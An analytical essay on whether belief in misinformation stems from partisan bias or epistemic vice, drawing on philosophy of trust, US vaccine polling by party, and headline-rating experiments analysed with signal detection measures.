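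Helen is also not gullible in the ordinary sense, since she rejects most of what Democrats tell her. Millar denies that she is lazy too, since nobody calls a person lazy for believing Anthony Fauci, then the US government's best-known infectious disease expert, when he said that Covid-19 was more dangerous than flu. More reflection might not have helped her either if she knew little about election security. Trump voters who knew more about politics and followed the news closely were more likely to believe that he had lost through fraud. But Woodard cites studies in which politically sophisticated people relied less on party, so knowledge does not always have the same effect.

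Van Doorn argues against a related view, that people are careless about the truth because loyalty matters more to them. In one experiment, people took longer to process information when it came with a party's endorsement, which would be surprising if they were using the endorsement to avoid thinking. But they may have spent the extra time finding reasons to agree with their side. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) provide better evidence. When people reasoned more about climate change, their judgements fitted their prior beliefs more closely, but the effect of partisanship did not grow. Van Doorn concludes that people do not use extra thought to protect their identities, though this leaves open how much loyalty influenced their first reactions.

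On Millar's own account, people judge a source by its competence, or how likely it is to know the answer, and its benevolence, or whether it has their interests at heart. Sharing a party is some evidence of both. People go wrong when they give this evidence too much weight and so believe a co-partisan when better testimony is available. Millar's example is a conservative who trusts the television host Tucker Carlson over Fauci about vaccine safety. She may have good reason to think Fauci is biased, but she knows that he, unlike Carlson, has the training to assess vaccines.

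Millar adds that Fauci was in a poor position to deceive conservatives because he was speaking to everyone, so a lie about the virus would have misled Democrats too. This argument works less well for the election, because a Democratic official who falsely denied fraud would have misled Democrats to their own advantage. Helen therefore has a better reason to distrust Democrats about the election than about vaccines. Millar's diagnosis still fits her, because she ignored Republicans who were well placed to know whether there had been fraud, and instead trusted the losing candidate, who was poorly placed to be impartial.

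In an experiment, Druckman and colleagues found that party endorsements can outweigh the strength of arguments. They gave people a strong argument on one side of a policy question and a weak one on the other. When parties weren't mentioned, people's views moved towards the side with the stronger argument. When the researchers said that members of Congress from the participants' own party backed the other side and that the opposing party was against it, people moved towards that side instead. However, the experiment was about policies, and shared values are a better reason to defer to one's party on policy than on questions of fact.

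Millar calls this failure a lack of discernment, meaning not trusting the right sources to the right extent. (Psychologists use "discernment" for how well people tell true claims from false ones.) Van Doorn accepts that some partisans make this mistake, but argues that they may still be aiming at the truth. Both can be right, because a person can sincerely want the truth and use a poor method of finding it. Helen's trust would then not be a vice on a theory that requires bad motives, but it would be one on a theory based only on effects if it regularly led her into error and she could fairly be criticised for it.

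The practical consequences are less clear. In 2021 Millar argued that individuals bear no significant responsibility for the harm misinformation does, and that only changes to the information environment can be effective. The later paper calls it "an especially pressing question" whether education or training could make people more discerning. These positions are compatible if a person can deserve criticism for a belief without being responsible for its effects on society. But if training worked, changing the environment would not be the only effective remedy.

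### Would the fault show outside politics?

If Helen generally trusts the wrong people, we would expect her to choose bad doctors and mechanics too. If she makes the mistake only in politics, her partisan identity explains more of it than her character does. In the shape-recognition experiment by Marks and colleagues, participants preferred help from people who shared their politics, even when track records showed others were more accurate. Woodard compares this to thinking a mechanic is worse at his job because of how he votes. Even Rini accepts that partisan trust becomes a vice when it extends to subjects unrelated to politics.

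Van Doorn's explanation is that participants expected co-partisans to be more honest. This does not fit well with the track records, because someone who had been answering dishonestly would have had a poor record.

The fault can therefore appear outside politics, but this experiment shows it only where people know each other's views. Helen might choose her mechanic sensibly until she notices the sticker on his car. A questionnaire like the Epistemic Vice Scale would probably miss this, because its questions are about curiosity, hasty decisions and overconfidence in general. Someone who is curious and careful but trusts her party's leaders far too much could get a low vice score. If she believed in the fraud, researchers would attribute her belief to party, although on Millar's account she believed it because of a vice. We therefore cannot learn whether partisan trust is itself a vice by comparing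 how well party and the vice scale predict belief.

### When partisanship produces the vice

Party competition might also make people worse thinkers. Woodard reviews research in which people who had partisan cues ignored information that was more valuable and learned less about the candidates. Lavine and colleagues found that wholeheartedly loyal partisans often chose a policy their party endorsed even when another was clearly closer to their own values, while partisans with mixed feelings about their party did not.

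The research shows people handling information badly when they know what their party thinks. After years of this, a person might get into the habit of judging quickly and not reconsidering, but the research does not establish that people acquire a lasting vice, or that they would think any worse about subjects that have no party labels.

If partisanship does produce lasting vices, a common statistical method will understate its importance. Researchers often control for vice, which means comparing people who have the same vice score, to see what partisanship adds. In an invented example, measured in standard deviations, an increase of 1 in partisanship raises vice by 0.5, and an increase of 1 in vice raises false belief by 0.6. Partisanship also raises false belief by 0.1 without going through vice. Its total effect is

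0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4

A researcher who controls for vice removes the part of partisanship's effect that runs through vice, and reports an effect of only 0.1. Vice explains 42 per cent of the variance in belief, and adding partisanship raises this by less than one percentage point. Partisanship by itself explains 16 per cent and causes some of the vice, but the researcher might conclude from the small increase that it hardly matters.

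Exactly the same correlations would appear if vice made people partisan instead, for example because rigid thinkers are drawn to strong party loyalties. The estimate of 0.1 would then be correct:

| | If partisanship produces vice | If vice produces partisanship |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of partisanship on false belief | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| True effect of vice on false belief | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Estimate for partisanship after controlling for vice | 0.10 | 0.10 |

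Researchers cannot distinguish these two situations by surveying people only once. But in Meyer and colleagues' study of Covid-19 myths, controlling for vice is unlikely to have hidden a large difference between the parties. Party was only weakly correlated with belief before any controls, and that correlation includes any influence party has through vice.

Answers to the questionnaires might also reflect people's politics. Levy suspects this is true of the humility questionnaire that Meyer and Alfano used. One of its statements is about appreciating being corrected, and Levy thinks educated, left-leaning people know they are supposed to agree with it. The same people tend to reject conspiracy theories. If he is right, controlling for humility removes part of the effect of politics, whether or not partisanship makes anyone less humble.

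Comparing Republicans with Democrats could also miss an effect that strong partisans on both sides share. If intense loyalty makes both equally rigid, the two parties will have the same average vice score, and party will seem unrelated to vice. To detect the effect, researchers would have to measure how strongly people are attached to their party.

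## How a factual question becomes a party question

Supporters of two parties can detest each other and still agree about most facts, so a population can become polarised without most factual topics becoming politicised.

American opinion on childhood vaccines shows that a population can be deeply polarised before a topic becomes politicised. Affective polarisation had been growing in the United States for decades by February 2015, when Pew Research Center asked 1,003 adults whether vaccines for diseases such as measles, mumps and rubella were safe for healthy children. Eighty-nine per cent of Republicans and 87 per cent of Democrats said yes. Politicians were not neatly divided by party either. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that some Democratic legislators had joined Republicans in fighting vaccine requirements, while some Republicans were trying to increase vaccination.

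By October 2026, 93 per cent of Democrats but only 61 per cent of Republicans rejected the claim that vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent, according to a Gallup poll reported in *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers* (Walker, 2026).

### How supporters learn their side's answer

On the usual account, the leaders of two parties take opposed positions on a question, and sympathetic media repeat those positions. Supporters then learn which answer their side gives, and giving that answer becomes a sign of loyalty. Political scientists call a signal from a party or its leaders a cue.

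Such cues quickly appeared for Covid-19 vaccines. Democratic and Republican politicians told the public markedly different things about the vaccines' safety and effectiveness, according to *No negative effect of mentioning COVID-19 vaccine in influenza vaccine encouragements*. Motta (2023), in *Is partisan conflict over COVID-19 vaccination eroding support for childhood vaccine mandates?*, suggests that Republican politicians and partisan news outlets may have exposed their audiences to more vaccine misinformation and played down the pandemic.

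Republicans were not simply copying Donald Trump, however. His administration had paid for much of the vaccines' development. When he recommended them at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of his supporters booed. They may have been following other politicians and television hosts, or may have already made up their minds.

In studies published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested whether people take their position on a policy from their party. Liberal and conservative students read about a welfare programme that paid a family with one child either about $800 or $250 a month. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the programme, they sided with their own party, and the programme's content made hardly any difference. The students denied that their party had influenced them,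 but they expected their opponents to be influenced in this way.

Welfare is a policy question, but Cohen found in one study that the party label also changed what students assumed to be true about the programme. A party cue could alter factual beliefs about a vaccine in the same way. The effect is probably smaller outside the laboratory, because Cohen's students knew little else about the programmes, whereas most parents know children who have had the measles vaccine. The voters Tappin and colleagues studied also continued to respond to arguments that their own leader rejected.

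It is harder to show that an answer has become a sign of loyalty. Voinea, Marin and Vică (2023), in *The moral source of collective irrationality during COVID-19 vaccination campaigns*, argue that people used their position on Covid-19 vaccination to signal a whole set of values and beliefs. They note that sceptics did not necessarily distrust medicine as a whole. They also cite international research on prejudice between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, which suggests that people drew conclusions about each other from vaccination status but does not suggest that those conclusions were about party.

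### Vaccine opinion by party

Support for childhood vaccination began to fall before the parties diverged. Gallup found that 94 per cent of Americans called it extremely or very important in 2001, and 84 per cent did in both 2015 and 2019. In 2015, Pew found Republicans and Democrats equally likely to consider vaccines safe. Doubt can therefore spread without party leaders promoting it, as it did in Britain after Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine.

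In 2016 Republicans viewed the MMR vaccine, if anything, slightly more favourably than the country as a whole. Among Republicans, 91 per cent said that its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 88 per cent of all Americans (The 19th, 2025). Republican support for vaccines has since fallen on several measures. The table combines figures from Gallup and Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025).

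| Republicans who say that | Before the pandemic | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| The MMR vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks (Pew) | 91% (2016) | 78% (2025) |
| Schools should require the MMR vaccine (Pew) | 79% (2019) | 57% (2023), 52% (2025) |
| Vaccinating children is extremely important (Gallup) | 52% (2019) | 28% (2024), 27% (2026) |

Walker labels the last figure "extremely or very" important, but it almost certainly covers "extremely important" alone. In Gallup (2024), 28 per cent of Republicans chose "extremely important" and another 26 per cent chose "very important".

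Democrats' support for the school requirement has remained stable, and 92 per cent said in 2025 that the MMR vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks. The requirement is a matter of policy, so a person can oppose it while believing that the vaccine is safe. In 2015, Pew Research Center had already found modest party divisions over compulsory vaccination, although the parties agreed about safety.

Much of the factual divide is between people who reject a myth and people who are unsure about it. When Gallup asked in 2024 whether certain vaccines cause autism, 59 per cent of Democrats said no. Among Republicans, 20 per cent said no, 20 per cent said yes and 60 per cent were unsure. KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, found a similar pattern in May when it asked 2,480 adults about four vaccine myths. It placed 44 per cent of Republicans and 18 per cent of Democrats in a "mixed middle"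 of people who gave a mixture of answers and were uncertain about at least half of the myths. Only 8 per cent of all adults leaned towards believing all four.

The divide also has limits. In a 2025 survey of parents, KFF found that large majorities in both parties considered the MMR and polio vaccines safe and important.

### What the timing rules out

Between December 2019 and July 2024, the share of Republicans who called childhood vaccination extremely important fell by nearly half. If epistemic vice alone explained the drop, Republicans would have had to become much worse thinkers in under five years while Democrats did not. But gullibility, carelessness and dogmatism are lasting dispositions, and there is no sign that they changed that quickly in one party.

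The same argument counts against hostility between the parties as a complete explanation. Republicans and Democrats were already strongly hostile to each other in 2015, when they agreed that vaccines were safe. The pandemic, the new vaccines and the long political fight over whether to require them came later, between 2019 and 2024.

*COVID-19 and vaccine hesitancy* tracked changes over a shorter period, following people from March to August 2020 and measuring their attitudes on a seven-point scale. Republicans became less favourable towards a Covid-19 vaccine, while Democrats showed no significant trend. Attitudes to vaccination in general worsened in both parties, but about twice as fast among Republicans.

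At the start of that study, however, Democrats already had more favourable attitudes to vaccination in general, by 5.83 to 5.17. No Covid-19 vaccine existed yet, so the dispute over those vaccines cannot have created all of the gap. Some of it may have opened between 2016 and 2020, or Pew's earlier questions may have missed a difference in how strongly people approved of vaccines.

*Politics in Public Health* compares US states before and after Joe Biden's inauguration in January 2021. More people refused Covid-19 vaccines in states where Trump had done better, and the coefficient for this relationship rose from 0.15 to 0.21 in the month after the inauguration. The vaccines were the same, but a Democratic president was now promoting them. *Behind political affiliation* finds that the gap in vaccination between safe Democratic and safe Republican counties widened after spring 2021. This is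 weaker evidence for the effect of cues, because all adults became eligible that spring, which could have revealed differences in willingness that scarcity had hidden.

Trust in the CDC also changed quickly. In March 2020, about 85 per cent of people in each party trusted the agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*. CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* reports that the share of Democrats who trusted the agency's vaccine information fell from 88 per cent in September 2023 to 55 per cent in January 2026. By then Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing opponent of vaccines, was health secretary.

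The Trump administration had just cut the number of vaccines recommended for routine use in children, which gave anyone who thought the old recommendations were sound a reason to trust the agency less. Democrats' loss of trust therefore need not reflect blind partisanship, and a sudden rise in cynicism among them would be a strange explanation.

Republicans' reactions are harder to explain by cues. Their trust in the CDC's vaccine information fell from about 51 per cent in April 2025 to 43 per cent in January 2026, although their own party ran the agency. Kennedy's appointment also seems to have barely changed their view of vaccines. In Gallup's polls, 62 per cent of Republicans in 2024 and 61 per cent in 2026 rejected the claim that vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent. Perhaps the people most willing to follow such cues had already done so.

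### Other ways a gap could open

A trait can determine who follows a cue even if the trait itself does not change. Suppose that 30 per cent of each party's supporters believe whatever their own leaders tell them. At first, 10 per cent of supporters with this trait and 10 per cent of those without it believe a false claim, in both parties. Party A's leaders then endorse the claim, and 80 per cent of A's supporters hear them. Among A's supporters with the trait, belief rises from 10 to 82 per cent (10 + 0.8 × 90). Among all of A's supporters, it rises to about 32 per cent, while among B's it stays at 10 per cent.

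The trait is equally common in both parties and has not changed, so the cue caused the 22-point gap. But a researcher who surveyed party A afterwards would find that 82 per cent of people with the trait believed the claim, compared with 10 per cent of the rest, and could correctly conclude that the trait explains who believes it. Vice may therefore explain much of the difference in belief within a party, even if the argument from timing is correct.

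Some vaccine sceptics may have switched parties without changing their minds, much as Kennedy left the Democrats in 2023 and endorsed Trump in 2024. Switching alone would have left national opinion unchanged, but the share of Americans who supported the school requirement fell from 82 per cent in 2019 to 69 per cent in 2025. If Republicans and people who lean towards them are about half the public, the 27-point fall in their support is enough to account for the whole national decline.

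People switching parties may matter more for the question about the MMR vaccine's benefits. The national figure fell only from 88 to 84 per cent between 2016 and 2025, although the Republican figure fell by 13 points. Everyone else must have become more favourable on average, as we would expect if some sceptics had moved to the Republican side.

The supply of false claims might also have grown. Gallup's national figures suggest that quantity alone is a poor explanation:

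| | 2001 | 2015 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard a great deal or a fair amount about possible disadvantages of vaccines | 39% | 73% | 79% | 63% |
| Think vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent | 6% | 9% | 11% | 20% |

Between 2001 and 2015, many more people reported hearing about disadvantages of vaccines, but the number who thought vaccines dangerous rose only slightly. After 2019, people reported hearing less about disadvantages, while the number who thought vaccines dangerous nearly doubled. People may misremember what they have heard, and some disadvantages of vaccines are real. The figures also don't show who people heard about the disadvantages from, and people may take a claim more seriously from a politician they trust than from an unfamiliar website.

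### Politicians as sources of misinformation

Politicians' false claims reach unusually large audiences. Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute studied 225 claims about Covid-19 that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading in early 2020. Politicians, celebrities and other prominent people accounted for 20 per cent of the claims but 69 per cent of the engagement on social media. Engagement includes angry replies as well as approving shares, so they were not necessarily responsible for 69 per cent of false beliefs.

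Some of these politicians now control what the government tells the public about vaccines. The 19th reports that Kennedy has questioned the safety of the MMR vaccine without evidence, and that Trump has spread misinformation about childhood vaccines. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) describes a federal policy of recommending fewer routine vaccinations and expressing more scepticism about the safety and effectiveness of some vaccines. Parents who consult an official source, as careful people normally do, may now come away with more doubts than they had before.

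Politicians can also adopt false beliefs that are already popular. In 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for the MMR vaccine to be split into three separate injections, given over several visits. KFF (2026) found that about half of parents mistakenly believe that spacing out vaccines is healthier for children. Parents had been hearing this idea since at least 2007, when the paediatrician Robert Sears published a book with an alternative vaccine schedule. The order may make the belief more popular among Republicans.

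### The same vaccines in Britain and Italy

In Britain, Conservative voters were more likely than others to have had a Covid-19 vaccine. *Partisanship and Covid-19 vaccination in the UK* analyses a YouGov survey from autumn 2021, when a Conservative government was running the vaccination campaign. After controls for age, class, region and other characteristics, the difference shrank, but Conservative voters' odds of being vaccinated were still about 37 per cent higher. If conservative values or habits of thought led people to reject the vaccines, British conservatives should have been less likely to have had one.

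Italy's partisan divide over vaccination was more like that of the United States. *Resistance to COVID-19 vaccination and the social contract* reports that 9.6 per cent of right-wing parties' supporters were unvaccinated, compared with 1.5 per cent of left-wing parties' supporters. Left-wing leaders had also more consistently supported the government's efforts to make vaccination compulsory. However, vaccination varied between supporters of different right-wing parties, so being on the right was not enough to predict refusal.

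These comparisons suggest that the positions of particular parties matter, but they are not conclusive, because the three countries also differed in their rules, their health services and how much people trusted the government.

### Was the disagreement moral?

Voinea and colleagues think that much of the dispute over Covid-19 vaccines was about values. People who wanted the vaccine saw getting it as a duty to protect the vulnerable. Many of those who refused cared more about personal freedom or the purity of the body. Each side thought the other was morally wrong, and pressure to conform then influenced people who had not weighed these values for themselves. Refusal therefore doesn't show that someone was misinformed, and better information might not have changed their mind.

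The polls partly support this explanation. Republicans turned against the school requirement much more than they turned against the MMR vaccine itself, which makes sense if compulsion was their main objection. But moral disagreement does not directly explain why 32 per cent of Republicans told Gallup in 2024 that vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent, since someone can value freedom and still know that measles is more dangerous than the vaccine. People who object to a mandate may come to believe claims that make it look worse, but the polls provide no evidence that this happened.

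The timing problem also applies to moralisation. Americans on the right already valued personal freedom in 2015, when they were as likely as Democrats to consider vaccines safe. Something must have connected that value to vaccination later, and the political fight over mandates is the obvious candidate. British Conservatives also care about personal freedom, but their own government was urging them to get vaccinated. Moralisation is therefore more plausible as part of politicisation than as an alternative to it.

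### Political narratives

In *The Rise of Polarization* (2025), the philosopher Manuel Almagro argues that such connections form through political narratives, which arrange events into a story that gives them an emotional meaning. A vaccine mandate, for example, would fit easily into a story in which officials and experts are taking away ordinary people's freedom.

Almagro thinks narratives also cause affective polarisation. Lynch (2026), in *Political Narratives and Concrete Democratic Hope*, recounts Almagro's main example. Almagro returned to his family in Ceuta after some years away and found that their views had become similar to the Spanish far right's. They still volunteered and helped people in need, but the story they told about politics had changed, and one relative planned to vote for the far-right party Vox. On this account, a person can come to dislike the other side because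 a story makes sense of her experience. Almagro argues that this can be rational, since people with different experiences may reasonably draw different conclusions from the same information.

Almagro thinks it matters less whether the people who accept these narratives are poor thinkers, because political actors often craft the narratives to divide the public. Lynch largely agrees, but objects that a narrative can lead people to believe particular falsehoods without evidence, which can be irrational however well the narrative fits their lives. Almagro also holds that narratives are neither true nor false. Lynch replies that a person's confidence must then be in the claims a narrative contains, which can be checked.

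The example of Almagro's family does not show whether the hostility or the acceptance of the narrative came first. People who already dislike immigrants or the left may choose narratives that justify their dislike. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure people's hostility and their acceptance of a narrative before and after the narrative became common.

Lynch adds that individual fault still matters when the individual is powerful, and gives the example of a health secretary who relies on shoddy evidence. A health secretary who believes a false claim about vaccines can put it into official advice, whereas a careless voter who believes it may persuade a few friends.

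## Carelessness and partisan bias in headline experiments

Polls can show that Republicans and Democrats hold different beliefs about vaccines, but not whether the people who are wrong were careless or favoured their own side. Psychologists test this by showing all participants the same mix of true and false headlines, some favourable to Democrats and some to Republicans. Careless readers should misjudge both kinds, while partisan readers should believe too many headlines that favour their own side and too few that favour the other.

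### The standard experiment

The best-known example comes from Pennycook and Rand, in *Lazy, not biased* (2019). In January 2017 they showed 802 people on Mechanical Turk 15 true headlines from mainstream news outlets and 15 false ones from Snopes, a fact-checking website. Each looked like a Facebook post, with a picture and the name of a source. Five headlines of each type suited Democrats, five suited Republicans and five were not political. In one false story, a federal court granted the authority to remove Trump from office, and in another, Hillary Clinton was drunk on election night. Participants rated the accuracy of each headline on a four-point scale.

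They then took a seven-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's most famous question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The correct price for the ball is 5 cents, but most people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Pennycook and Rand used the test to compare two predictions. If Kahan is right that people use their reasoning skills to defend their group's beliefs, people with high scores should believe more of the false headlines that suit their own side. If reasoning mainly helps people see what is true, high scorers should be better at telling true headlines from false ones, whichever side the headlines suit.

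### "Lazy, not biased"

The results favoured the second prediction. The correlation between test scores and discernment was 0.27 in the first study and 0.22 in a second study of 2,644 people, so the scores accounted for about 7 and 5 per cent of the variance. Reflective people did not believe more of their own side's false headlines. Among Clinton supporters, the correlation between test scores and belief in false pro-Democratic headlines was −0.25 in the first study and −0.20 in the second. Among Trump supporters, the correlation for false pro-Republican headlines was −0.08 in the first study, which was not statistically significant, and −0.14 in the second.

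Participants were also better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines suited their political side, by 0.32 standard deviations in the first study and 0.18 in the second. Pennycook and Rand concluded that the usual cause of belief in fake news is too little thinking, rather than reasoning that serves to protect a person's identity.

Plausibility seems to explain how reflection helps. A separate group had rated how likely each of the 44 political headlines was to be true. The less plausible the headline, the more strongly high test scores were associated with disbelief, and this relationship was very strong (correlations of 0.80 among Clinton supporters and 0.82 among Trump supporters). The party a headline favoured made no significant difference. This fits the earlier evidence that thinking style matters most for far-fetched claims.

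Inattentive participants are less of a problem here than in the survey of Covid-19 myths. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on both the test and the headlines, which could create a correlation between them. But Pennycook and Rand got similar results when they counted how often people gave the tempting wrong answer, such as 10 cents, instead of how often they were right. Random clicking would not produce that mistake so reliably.

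It is less clear that a low score shows carelessness. Pennycook and Rand accept that the test partly measures skill with numbers. A person who tries hard but still cannot work out the price of the ball does not deserve criticism for it, so a low score is not always a sign of vice.

A more serious problem for the claim that people are not biased is that supporters of each candidate rated their own side's false headlines as more accurate than the other side's. Pennycook and Rand suggest that the two camps simply began with different beliefs about what was plausible. They also took the better discernment of own-side headlines as evidence against motivated reasoning, but discernment cannot detect a bias that raises ratings of true and false headlines equally. It is the difference between a person's ratings of true and false headlines, so it stays the same if she adds one point to every headline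 that suits her side.

### Measuring discernment and bias separately

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, provides a separate measure for each. Let H be the share of true headlines that a person calls true, and F the share of false headlines that she calls true. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 0.5 becomes 0, larger shares become positive and smaller shares become negative. The first measure, d′, is discernment, which is 0 for someone who calls the same share of true and false headlines true. The second, c, is the person's threshold, or how convincing a headline must be before she calls it true. It is negative if she leans towards calling headlines true and positive if she leans towards calling them false.

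Here is an invented reader:

| Headlines that | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suit her side | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.84 | −0.25 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Offend her side | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.84 | 1.09 | +0.29 |

She distinguishes true headlines from false ones equally well whichever side they favour, but she believes twice as many false headlines when they favour her own side. Her partisan bias is the difference between her thresholds for believing headlines that favour each side, about 0.59.

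A careless reader should have low discernment (d′) for headlines of every kind, and a gullible reader should have a low threshold for believing them (c). A partisan should have a lower threshold for her own side's headlines. Surveys that measure only belief in false claims, such as Meyer and colleagues' study of Covid-19 myths, cannot separate these patterns. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) measure discernment, the general threshold and bias towards one's own side as separate factors. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use these factors in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* to study 15 ways in which people differ.

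Improving discernment and removing bias would also have different effects on the invented reader:

| | Own side's false headlines she believes | Other side's false headlines she believes | All false headlines she believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As she is | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Better discernment (d′ = 1.5), same bias | 32% | 15% | 24% |
| Same discernment, no bias | 29% | 29% | 29% |

Without her bias, she would believe almost as many false headlines as before, but they would no longer favour her side. This assumes that she sees equal numbers of false headlines that suit her side and that go against it. Pennycook and Rand cite a study of Facebook in which only 24 per cent of the political stories in liberals' feeds, and 35 per cent in conservatives', went against the user's politics. If three quarters of the false headlines she sees suit her side, she believes 35 per cent of all the false headlines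 she sees. Better discernment would reduce this to 28 per cent and removing her bias would reduce it to 29 per cent, which is about the same improvement.

### The same data, analysed again

Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, applied these measures to Pennycook and Rand's data. Reflective people again had better discernment. But participants had a clearly lower threshold for accepting headlines that suited their politics, and this bias was about the same size in reflective and unreflective people. Batailler and colleagues conclude that people can fall for fake news through either lazy thinking or partisan bias.

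In the two studies combined, test scores accounted for about 2.6 per cent of the variance in discernment, and whether the headline suited the reader's politics accounted for about 4 per cent of the variance in thresholds. These percentages do not show which factor matters more, because they describe different quantities. Batailler and colleagues warn that the studies used few headlines, so a different selection might have given different results.

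Pennycook and Rand (2021) distinguish discernment from overall belief, which is how much news a person believes, accurate or not. Researchers can still miss partisan bias if they do not calculate overall belief separately for each side. The invented reader's thresholds of −0.29 and +0.29, for example, average to zero, so she would seem to have no bias.

People may have a lower threshold for accepting own-side news because of motivated reasoning or, as Batailler and colleagues acknowledge, because of a preference for news that fits their earlier beliefs. The experiments therefore show partisan bias, but not that people are protecting their identities.

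### New experiments without named sources

In most headline experiments, false stories appear under the names of dubious websites and true stories under those of well-known news outlets, so participants can do well by recognising the outlet. In *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, Gawronski, Ng and Luke removed the sources and used 60 headlines, 15 for each combination of party and truth. They ran four experiments with 2,423 Democrats and Republicans in total.

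Participants could tell true headlines from false ones to a considerable extent, but their partisan bias was large. Discernment and bias were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.17 when people judged whether headlines were true. In the first experiment, people who thought they were good at recognising made-up news had better discernment (a correlation of 0.27) but were also more biased (0.25).

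Gawronski and colleagues report that bias predicted susceptibility to misinformation more strongly and reliably than discernment did. They analysed false headlines that suited participants' politics separately from those that went against them. More biased participants tended to believe the first kind more and the second kind less. These effects partly cancel out in a count of all the false headlines a person believes, as they do for the invented reader. Bias may therefore predict which falsehoods people believe better than it predicts how many they believe.

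### Giving people time to think

The link between reflection and discernment might come from prior knowledge rather than from thinking about the headlines. Gawronski and colleagues point out that reflective people may check facts more often in everyday life and so know more when the experiment begins. If that is the whole explanation, asking other people to stop and think will not help them.

Researchers can change how much people think while they read headlines. In 2020 Bago, Rand and Pennycook found that deliberation reduced belief in false headlines but not in true ones. However, the headlines came with sources, so extra thought may only have led participants to pay more attention to the website's name.

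In their second experiment, Gawronski and colleagues repeated the test without sources. Of the 361 people who judged whether headlines were true, about half had to give their first reaction within seven seconds. The others had unlimited time and were told to read carefully and think. Those with more time had better discernment, but the effect was small. Their partisan bias was not significantly different from that of the first group.

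This is good evidence that thinking itself helps a little. The experiment may underestimate how much it could help, because the two conditions were not very different. Seven seconds is long enough to have some doubts about a headline, and people in the unlimited condition took only roughly four seconds longer per headline, or about four minutes over the whole experiment. But more time would not give anyone new information. A participant who knows nothing about a story can only judge whether it sounds likely, and that judgement may already depend on her politics.

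### Thirty-one experiments together

Individual experiments use few headlines, and their results often differ. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) therefore combined the original data from 31 experiments, in which 11,561 Americans made 256,337 judgements about whether headlines were true. They were right 68 per cent of the time, and did about equally well on true and false headlines.

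The table gives each factor's estimated effect when the others are at their average. Average discernment was 1.19. In the right-hand column, a positive number means people called more headlines true, the opposite of the sign convention for c.

| | Discernment | Tendency to call headlines true |
|---|---|---|
| Better analytic thinking | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Republican instead of Democrat | −0.42 | +0.12 |
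| Older | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| More education | +0.07 (uncertain) | +0.10 |
| Headline suits the reader's side | +0.10 (uncertain) | +0.29 |

Analytic thinking, measured with the Cognitive Reflection Test, had the largest estimated effect on discernment. The estimates can't be strictly ranked, because test scores take many values while party takes only two in this analysis. Whether the headline suited the reader's politics mainly affected the threshold, as Batailler and colleagues had also found. Sultan and colleagues found no credible difference between Democrats and Republicans in the size of this bias, although Batailler and colleagues had found more of it among Republicans in Pennycook and Rand's data.

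Sultan and colleagues found some support for Kahan's prediction. Partisan bias was slightly greater among people with better analytic thinking (an estimate of 0.16). They recommend caution, because the effect is small and studies with large, representative samples have not found it. Overall, the evidence gives little reason to think that reflection makes people much more biased, and even less reason to think that it makes them less biased.

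Older people told true headlines from false ones better than younger people did, and were more sceptical in general. However, Sultan and colleagues note that older people who take part in online studies are probably better with computers than others their age.

Sultan and colleagues found that education had almost no effect on discernment. By contrast, in Walke and Nürnberger's (2026) review, *Belief in False Information*, 11 of 12 studies linked low education to belief in false information. Part of the difference may come from the methods. Sultan and colleagues controlled for analytic thinking, which removes any benefit schooling has through teaching people to think analytically. Walke and Nürnberger counted how many studies found a link, not how strong it was. In both of Pennycook and Rand's studies, the correlation between education and discernment was only 0.13 even before they controlled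 for other factors.

Some of what looks like partisan bias could be due to familiarity. In the six experiments that measured familiarity, people were much more likely to call a headline true if they said they had seen it before, whether or not it was true. People probably see more of the stories that suit their own side, so Sultan and colleagues think familiarity might explain part or even all of the partisan effect. If so, people's social networks and news sources would produce the bias by determining which stories people see repeatedly.

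### How the choice of headlines affects the result

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether truth or party matters more. According to Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth*, a 2021 review estimated that truth had more than four times the effect of a match with the reader's politics. Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024), in *When politics trumps truth*, set out to address methodological problems in earlier research. They tested 630 people and then another 1,100, matching both samples to the US census, and found that people tended to put party ahead of truth.

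Such a reversal does not require readers to become more partisan. In the first example, the invented reader calls 80 per cent of true headlines and 40 per cent of false ones true when they suit her side, and 60 and 20 per cent when they don't. Truth makes a difference of 40 percentage points and party a difference of 20. Now suppose that a researcher keeps the same true headlines but replaces the false ones with more plausible stories:

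| Headlines she calls true | True, suits her side | False, suits her side | True, offends her side | False, offends her side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With far-fetched false stories | 80% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| With plausible false stories | 80% | 67% | 60% | 44% |

Truth now makes a difference of 13 to 16 points, and party a difference of 20 to 23. Her partisan bias, the gap of 0.59 between her thresholds, is the same in both cases. Whether an experiment finds that truth matters more than party can therefore depend on how believable its false headlines are. To establish which matters more in general, researchers would need a representative sample of the news people see.

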